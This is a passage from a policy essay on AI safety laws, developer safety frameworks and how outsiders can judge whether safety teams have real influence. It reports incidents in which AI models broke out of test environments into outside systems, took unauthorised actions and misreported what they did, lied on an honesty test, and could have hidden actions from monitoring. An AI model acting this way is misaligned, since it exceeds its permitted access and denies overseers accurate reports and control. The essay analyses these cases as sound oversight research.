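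Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Suppose a framework requires an outside test before release, the test would take six weeks, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer could delete the requirement on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change three weeks later. A court would then have to decide whether an unpublished change can excuse the developer from following the framework on its website. If it can, the duty to follow the framework would do little to stop developers from dropping requirements when they are most inconvenient.

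OpenAI also has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, sets out the company's approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI designates a newer document as its framework under SB 53. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation." If the company departed from a practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had broken no legal duty.

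The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the Preparedness Framework seems to fit SB 53's broad definition of a framework, which is documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. OpenAI also says that the two documents together describe its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for how the company decides to release a model. A court might therefore refuse to let a company choose which of its safety documents binds it.

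A company can have an innocent reason to keep two documents. If OpenAI could be penalized for breaking any commitment in the Preparedness Framework, its lawyers might cut the Framework down to what the company was certain to do. A separate legal document lets the safety staff include more ambitious practices in the Framework. The scientists at Eastern University made a similar argument when they kept minor lapses out of the safety records. The argument has the same drawback here, because outsiders may credit the company with promises that nobody can enforce.

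The division also affects who controls the text. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer framework and decides which are required, although safety leaders can propose changes and a board committee reviews the important ones. Lawyers normally supervise legal documents. But if the legally binding framework gradually becomes the one that matters most inside the company, people whose job is to limit liability will have gained influence over safety policy, and managerialization could begin even if everyone means well.

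Some features of the laws discourage vague frameworks. California requires developers to describe how they define their thresholds, and publishing a framework without that description is itself a violation. The European code calls for measurable tiers. The small size of California's penalty also helps. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason either to remove a useful promise or to keep one.

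### Mention, relevance and deference

The stages in the study of court opinions were mention, relevance and deference. They describe how judges reason, so they fit statutes and promises only roughly, but they help show how much weight each statute or promise gives to a developer's safety structures.

The White House accord only mentions audits. AB 1405 regulates them but gives developers no legal benefit for being audited.

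SB 53 gives a developer's safety framework unusual legal weight, because a developer can break the law by failing to follow it. New York's and Illinois's laws are largely similar. But SB 53 doesn't make the framework proof of reasonable care when someone harmed by an AI model sues the developer. Illinois's law comes closest to requiring scrutiny instead of deference, because an auditor must examine the quality of the developer's controls.

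The European code comes closest to deference, because following it helps a company show that it complies with the law. But the AI Office receives the company's framework and model reports and can question them. Whether the office defers to the company will depend on how closely its staff read these documents and how often they ask for more information.

SB 813 expressly makes an audit relevant in court when a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm. Under the provision, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Read literally, this makes the audit's performance relevant even if the developer did badly in it. A careful judge would ask about the results, but the provision doesn't require that, and "not conclusive" still leaves room for a judge to give an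 unexamined audit great weight. Some lower courts accepted harassment policies at face value after *Faragher*, although that decision didn't require them to.

It is too early to say whether courts will defer to these structures. By early October 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect and the criteria for auditors under SB 813 did not yet exist, so no court could have deferred under them. SB 53 was in force, but a court can apply its penalties only if the Attorney General sues. The earliest deference is therefore likely to come from regulators. An official might read a well-organized framework, decide that the company seems responsible, and look no further. No court opinion would record that decision, so nobody could count such cases the way Edelman and colleagues counted theirs.

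### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, which would have had the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been a defense to a lawsuit against its developer or a company that used it, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

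A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate. Independent experts could update their standards more quickly, and protection from lawsuits would give companies a reason to take part.

The committee's staff objected that the protection would remove the main reason to be careful after certification. They imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving vehicles but puts them on the road anyway because their software is certified. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom may still have been sincere, as may the personnel managers who promoted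 grievance procedures.

The earlier illustration of compliance credit shows how demanding a certifier would have to be. In that example, a company faced $100 million in liability with a 10 percent chance of having to pay, and could choose between a $1 million cosmetic program and a $5 million substantive one. A full defense to liability works like a 100 percent credit. If the certifier rejects cosmetic programs with probability q and never rejects substantive ones, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

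cosmetic program: 1 + 0.10 × 100 × q = 1 + 10q

substantive program: 5

The company chooses the substantive program only if q is above 40 percent, compared with about 27 percent when the credit was 60 percent. A certifier whose income depends on the companies it examines has less reason than a prosecutor to reject any of them.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. This greatly weakened the protection, because someone who sues for negligence usually has to present evidence of carelessness anyway. The presumption might still have discouraged some lawsuits, much as a formal grievance procedure may discourage an employee's lawyer from suing.

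By June 2026 the bill had dropped even that and proposed a state commission to set safety standards for AI. In August its author removed the commission and the standards, a change that BSA, a software industry group, welcomed. Only a voluntary system for designating qualified auditors and the sentence about evidence remain. A company can pay the auditor that assesses it, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the results.

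The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, had argued that courts didn't need a new rule to take good certification into account. A developer could already cite its compliance with a strong standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a judge or jury could decide how much weight to give it. This seems right when a product causes harm. Arlen and Kraakman's argument supports a narrower protection, for the evidence that an audit creates. Lawmakers could limit how plaintiffs use the findings of a voluntary audit without excusing the developer from liability for the injury.

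A related proposal would let developers use automated tools to check their compliance and count the results as evidence of it. These tools could do some tasks well, such as confirming that a developer ran every test in its framework before release or reported an incident within 15 days. They could also record events as they happen, which would make the record harder to rewrite after an accident.

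Automated compliance tools work best on duties that are already easy to check. A program can verify that a test took place without being able to tell whether the test measures the danger. If regulators gave credit for a clean automated report, developers would have a reason to write frameworks that consist mostly of steps the software can confirm. Waldman's worry about privacy documentation applies here too. Regulators would be safer treating a clean report as evidence only about the steps the software checked.

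### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has already tried a law that depends heavily on companies' own judgment. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. The employer has to publish the ratio, but the law doesn't require the employer to reach any particular ratio or to stop using the tool.

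The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Only the employer knows how its recruiters use the output. An employer whose recruiters give the software's score and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

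In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that the law didn't cover their software, and an outsider can't tell which. An employer with a poor ratio has more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its software, so the published audits may give too favorable a picture.

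City officials did little to clear this up. In a 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The new AI laws define more clearly which developers they cover. They use revenue and computing power, which are both numbers, although a developer knows its own computing power much better than anyone else does. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a missing safety framework would attract attention that a missing hiring audit does not.

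SB 53 still gives developers similar discretion. A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to require one. AI companies update their models often, so a developer that sets a high threshold could make many updates without publishing anything, and outsiders would see only that no report had appeared. The law also lets a developer propose its own reasonable schedule for sending the state its summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Regulators could see how a developer was using its discretion over updates if it published a short notice each time it decided that an update did not need a report.

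### The case for starting with industry practice

Many supporters of these laws would accept most of this criticism and still defend the approach. In 2025, legislators didn't know which tests predict whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and developers knew somewhat more. A statute that named particular tests could have been out of date within a year. Requiring developers to publish their methods gives regulators and outside researchers a chance to compare them and learn which ones work. The coordinators Huising and Silbey studied wrote workable laboratory rules in a similar way, by first collecting what people in the laboratories already knew.

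Defenders can also point out that lawmakers have since added stronger requirements. An early version of SB 53 required yearly independent audits, but the legislature dropped them. An audit requirement also failed in New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois adopted one within a year of SB 53. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers.

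Some developers have changed their position too. In 2024 Anthropic thought that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but first needed years of experimentation. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A law that requires what large companies already do may be easier for them to follow than for small ones, so their support doesn't prove that the law is strict. But Amodei's proposal would let the government overrule developers on some releases, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect existing practice.

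SB 813 is evidence on the other side, because it did not change only in the industry's favor. Over 18 months it went from an approval system run by the Attorney General, to a commission with power to set standards, to a voluntary scheme with neither. It also lost its liability protection. Still, a legislature that starts with a modest law may not be able to strengthen it later, particularly if companies have organized around the first version. Congress could also override stricter state laws with a federal one based on the earlier consensus among states.

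What any stricter rules check matters as much as how strict they are. Illinois's audits mainly address the gap between policy and practice, by checking whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require. They could miss the gap between means and ends, in which a developer faithfully follows a framework that doesn't prevent the harm it targets. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, licensed verifiers would assess twice a year whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer complies with the law. Verifiers would need their own view of what an adequate framework contains, and would need to hold to it even when every developer's framework omits the same thing.

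## What AI developers' safety functions did when safety was costly

A safety team that has never stopped a launch or delayed a training run may be powerless, or it may have had nothing to stop because the products were safe or engineers fixed the problems before the team saw them. Suppose a review committee with real power would block one launch in 20, and a powerless one would block none. Ten launches without a block would raise the odds that the committee is powerless by a factor of only about 1.7, while 50 would raise them by a factor of about 13.

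Decisions that require a company to give something up are more informative, because a company that only wanted to look careful would avoid them. But a company may also make such a decision because it fears a lawsuit or bad press, because its own systems are insecure, or because the product doesn't work well. The decision is good evidence of a safety function's influence only if these other reasons would probably not have been enough to produce it.

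### Earlier ethics and safety teams

Technology companies employed people to work on AI ethics before they had safety frameworks. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed some of these employees in Silicon Valley. These "ethics owners" had colleagues who believed that talented engineers could judge ethical questions for themselves, that technology could fix the problems it caused, and that the market set the limits of what a company could do. Someone who wanted to stop a profitable product had to argue against all three beliefs.

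Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches. Their results were hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk. Both studies rely on what ethics staff said about their own work, and neither counts how often that work changed a product. But the studies make it plausible that a sincere and competent team could have little effect on launches.

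In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years for research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could fall far behind without clearly breaking it, and only the company had the usage records.

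### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If the company uses a model at that level on a large scale internally, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

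OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring would be inadequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI argued that it didn't need the safeguards because they applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

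The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson answered that tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. So the safety function supported the launch, at least on this question. Under the framework, the company's leaders make the final decision and a board committee oversees it.

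The text gives each side some support. The column that lists required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, but the adjacent column, which explains the danger, describes models that might escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, said the rule "probably" required misalignment safeguards at the High level. The commentary appeared before anyone had a stake in this launch, so it is decent evidence that the plain reading favored the critics and that the wording left some doubt.

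OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to act. The same document reports that a U.S. government testing center saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. Government experts ran those tests, so the result doesn't show that the model could work undirected, but it makes autonomy harder to rule out.

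OpenAI took the precaution that still allowed it to release the model and declined the one that would have meant better monitoring or less use of the model by its own staff, which could have slowed its research. One would expect this pattern if the safety function could add protections to a launch but couldn't delay the company's work, or if the Safety Advisory Group sincerely judged the risk to be low. No public authority has settled the dispute. California's Attorney General, the only official who can enforce SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

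The question came up again in July, when two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) quotes the founder of the Midas Project asking where the safeguards were now. The incident shows that the risk OpenAI had set aside in February was at most five months away, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

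### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strictest of the early frameworks. It committed the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

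Under the policy's 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed such changes and the board decided on them. People close to the safety function defended this change. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding such capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

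Karnofsky's reason is worth taking seriously, because a rule that punishes a company for an honest test result gives it an incentive to test badly. But without the penalty, the company no longer has to act on an alarming result. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let someone outside the company judge the results, although an outsider would have had trouble keeping up with the tests in 2026.

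Kaplan is right that a pause by one company may accomplish little if less careful companies carry on, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Keeping the pledge had since come to require a greater sacrifice, and Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." The timing is consistent with their prediction, but also with Anthropic having learned from two years of trying to apply its own rule.

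Anthropic at least changed the rule openly, before it was known to have broken it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, gives examples of other ways companies have avoided their own rules. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, up from 31.1 percent for the earlier model. The company first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then said that it had carried out more.

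These examples come from an advocacy group that wants stricter laws, and the companies would dispute parts of them. Still, xAI's departure from its framework is the easiest to recognize, because xAI had published a number. That could give lawyers a reason to advise other developers against publishing one.

### The training pauses

OpenAI's summer pause is the largest publicly known restraint by a frontier developer. After the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and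 delays" to research but does not quantify them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

The framework may have required more. At the Critical level, the higher of the two, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Some critics thought the unreleased model involved in the breach had reached this level. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, but conceded that the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels" and that the breach might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this.

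On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in another upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training was continuing under stricter controls, while much of the rest remained paused. Whether this complied with the rule depends on the word "specified," because a company can specify safeguards it hasn't finished building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the rule was under revision when it first threatened to stop a major project.

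A company with no interest in safety might also have paused. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and made front-page news. Its own research systems had turned out to be insecure, and any business would want to fix them before continuing. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell whether the group asked for the pause or learned of it afterward.

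The lasting demands on OpenAI's resources are better evidence than the two weeks. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it continues monitoring at that level after public attention fades, fear of bad press will be a poor explanation for it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources toward safety work, which is weaker evidence because the company can move them back.

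OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping a run. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The studies of diversity programs found that this kind of assigned responsibility worked well.

The rule was soon tested, on September 20, when a research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Unless staff had some reason to class the alert as less serious, they took far longer than the 30 minutes the rule allowed.

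OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause is better evidence of real concern for safety than the first, because the model had caused no reported damage and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The company was under heavy scrutiny by then, so publicity may have been a motive, but an organization that cared only about appearances could have ended the one run and kept quiet.

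The pause was short, and training resumed on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the rebuilt systems and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about these repairs comes from OpenAI, including its October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

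Anthropic also slowed down over the summer, after its own models had broken into outside organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The same rival explanations apply, and this account is also the company's own. But Anthropic paused some training six months after giving up its promise to do so, which suggests that a company may pause after an accident even without a pledge. The pledge was supposed to make Anthropic pause before an accident happened.

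### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what a user had authorized and had not always reported accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

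No published threshold seems to have required this decision. The Preparedness Framework's main requirements depend on a model's dangerous capabilities, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. A developer that did only what its framework strictly required could therefore have released the model. Jain's public explanation suggests that the safety staff favored holding it back, but it is less clear who made the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which doesn't commit the company to consulting either one.

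News that OpenAI had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns came a day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds. OpenAI gave up an improvement to its main product, but the loss was limited because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. By November it was describing GPT-6.1 Astra as held back rather than abandoned.

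Product quality is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Businesses don't want a software agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a sales department might have objected as strongly as a safety team. Suppose a company with an influential safety function would hold back such a model 60 percent of the time. If a company with a powerless safety function would hold it back 30 percent of the time for commercial reasons, then a decision to hold it back doubles the odds that the safety function has influence. If the flaws are bad enough for business to raise that 30 percent to 50 percent, the odds rise by only a fifth.

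Some evidence counts against a purely commercial reading. The model had also become less prone to "laziness," or giving up when a task became difficult, which customers would have valued. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Legal risk probably mattered too, since OpenAI could face claims if a customer's agent damaged someone else's systems. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the test results come from OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had reported on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

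On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these protections might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, but only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

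The top danger rating changed how OpenAI released a model and who could use it, but did not keep either model off the market. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough. The model that OpenAI did hold back had failed on reliability and honesty, where safety and commercial interests mostly align. No frontier developer is publicly known to have shelved a model that customers would have been entirely happy with.

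OpenAI has since used its restraint to argue for common rules. In a proposal described by RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it noted that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors. It wanted every leading developer to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Kaplan made a similar argument for dropping Anthropic's pledge, but OpenAI concluded that there should be thresholds. OpenAI's argument also implies that outsiders shouldn't count on it to keep pausing alone.

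### Telling Australia about the Medicare breach

Safety functions also advise on when to disclose a problem. One of OpenAI's experimental models gained access to an Australian health system database through a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia. Disclosure costs little money, but it is embarrassing and invites investigations, so companies have a motive to delay it.

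Late reporting also has a more innocent explanation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had done, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Even an honest company will report many incidents late if it finds them through a review like this. OpenAI also conceded in its technical report on the breach that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, which suggests that its staff did not always recognize incidents when they happened.

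The delay therefore has two parts. The time from the access until staff understood it reflects the quality of monitoring, while the time from then until the call to Australia reflects a decision. Only the second part bears on whether the safety function had influence. Judging OpenAI's conduct would require both dates from its internal records, along with any advice staff gave in between.

The rules allowed OpenAI to wait. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state of California, but it doesn't require them to warn a foreign government whose systems their models have entered. OpenAI's own governance framework covers external reporting of incidents, but a company that writes its own procedure can also decide which incidents are serious enough to trigger it. OpenAI did tell more than 100 organizations, which a company that wanted only to hide its failures would be unlikely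 to do. But it told them after the July breach had already made such failures public, when staying silent had become riskier.

### Scorecards

Several groups grade developers on their commitments, which could in principle replace this kind of case-by-case judgment, but most of them grade documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the U.S. government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting their models from theft, but the scores were based on public disclosures, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have received a zero.

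*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. These scores measure what companies promise, so a developer could score well by writing an ambitious framework and ignoring it, and Anthropic's score could fall after a change that had not yet affected any model.

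The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, comes somewhat closer to measuring conduct. Its expert panel considers things like safety testing and the treatment of whistleblowers, along with companies' survey answers. No company earned more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. However, the grades mix what companies do with what they disclose, and the reviewers had no access to internal decisions.

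The Midas Project's Watchtower, which tracks changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them, mostly covers the companies' conduct. It can include only violations that leave public traces, and The Midas Project also files complaints against the companies. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited and that the effectiveness of the frameworks was uncertain.

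Scores for disclosure and conduct can conflict. OpenAI published an admission that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. That admission should raise the company's score for disclosure, but it will count against the company in a tracker of violations. If conduct scores come to matter more than disclosure scores, developers will have a reason to omit such admissions.

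## How outsiders can test an internal safety function

A sign helps an outsider judge whether a safety function is substantive only if substantive functions show it much more often than merely symbolic ones do. A published safety framework is a weak sign because companies with symbolic functions publish one almost as often as companies with substantive ones. A documented delay of a valuable release is a stronger sign because the company gives something up by delaying.

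Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a developer's safety function is substantive.

| What the outsider learns | Share of substantive functions | Share of merely symbolic functions | New probability that the function is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has published a framework | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It has not published one | 5% | 10% | 33% |
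| It has a documented delay | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| It has no documented delay | 60% | 95% | 39% |

With even starting odds, the probability that a function is substantive is the share of substantive functions that fit the observation, divided by the sum of the two shares. After a delay, that is 40/(40 + 5), or 89 percent. Finding no delay lowers the probability only from 50 to 39 percent, because most substantive functions in the example never caused one either.

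An outsider should be careful about counting related signs as separate evidence. If a company announces a new committee, officer and framework in the same week, all three may come from one decision to improve its image.

A sign becomes less reliable once someone rewards it. Suppose regulators start to treat a delayed release as proof of care. A company could then announce an unrealistic release date, miss it for ordinary engineering reasons, and credit its safety team. If the share of symbolic functions with a documented delay rose from 5 to 30 percent, a delay would raise the probability that a function is substantive to only 57 percent. A sign stays more reliable if the reward isn't worth the trouble of faking it, or if the company can't predict what the outsider will check.

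### Documents, titles and budgets

Anyone can read a safety framework and compare it with earlier versions. The clearest failure is when a company removes a requirement shortly before it would have had to sacrifice something to meet it. Developers can avoid this by promising little in the first place, as OpenAI does when it writes that it "may" consult outside experts. To detect such weak promises, a reader could count the commitments in each version that an outsider could catch the company breaking. A falling count is a bad sign even if the document gets longer. But a developer may have dropped a test because it measured nothing useful, so the reader also has to look at the company's reasons and timing.

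An organization chart and a budget show more about who holds power, but usually only the company can supply them. An outsider would want to know who can stop a launch or a training run, who can overrule that person, and who sets that person's pay. A safety officer who can only give advice and who reports to the executive in charge of the product has little power. The same is true of a team whose promised resources never arrive, as reportedly happened with the computing power OpenAI pledged in 2023.

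A company can fake authority by giving an officer the written power to stop a launch and making it clear in private that she shouldn't use it. It can fake a budget by relabeling ordinary product work as safety spending. Dated records of the last launch she stopped, or of the computing power her team used each month, are harder to fake. They also help show whether the program works in practice, which is the last of the Justice Department's three questions about compliance programs and something an organization chart and a budget can't show.

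### Objections and overrides

The most direct evidence of influence is a record of what the safety staff objected to, what managers did about it, and why. The number of objections that managers accepted can mislead. If a review committee raises 50 objections in a year and managers accept all but the five that would have delayed a launch, the committee has had no influence over anything expensive. An outsider should therefore sort the objections by how much it would have cost the company to accept them.

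A company fails this test if managers reject nearly all costly objections, or if the safety staff raised none over a long series of risky launches. It can game the test by having staff file trivial objections for managers to accept while the real disputes take place by phone. It can also invite lawyers to the important meetings and claim legal privilege over the records. An auditor can make this harder by choosing a few launches and reconstructing each decision from draft reports, messages and calendars instead of relying on the official log.

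Companies seldom hand over internal records voluntarily, but a court can order them to. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose records that an invited evaluator could not demand.

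### Confidential interviews

Employees can tell an outsider which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots." The outsider should interview people who build the products as well as the safety staff, since Waldman found that a company's commitment to privacy may never reach its engineers. The outsider can ask engineers to name a decision that the safety team changed. If most can't name one or are afraid to answer, the safety function is probably weak.

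The company can manipulate interviews by choosing who takes part, preparing the interviewees beforehand, or sending someone to listen. The interviewer can reduce these problems by picking names at random and including former employees, who are freer to speak. But some of them will have left because they were unhappy, so their accounts may be too negative.

### Covert tests

A covert test shows how a structure treats someone who doesn't appear to be checking it. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports such a test of hotlines at nearly 250 companies. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives the details. Soltes drew 250 firms at random from 685 large and medium-sized American companies and sent them four messages over two months, about manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. Each message described something that might be about to go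 wrong and asked what to do, so a working hotline would have to answer.

A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced, or a link to the wrong page. One test call would have revealed many of these faults, so evidently nobody at those companies was making test calls. But more than 90 percent of the companies responded in good time, which counts against the claim that employers typically set up hotlines and ignore them.

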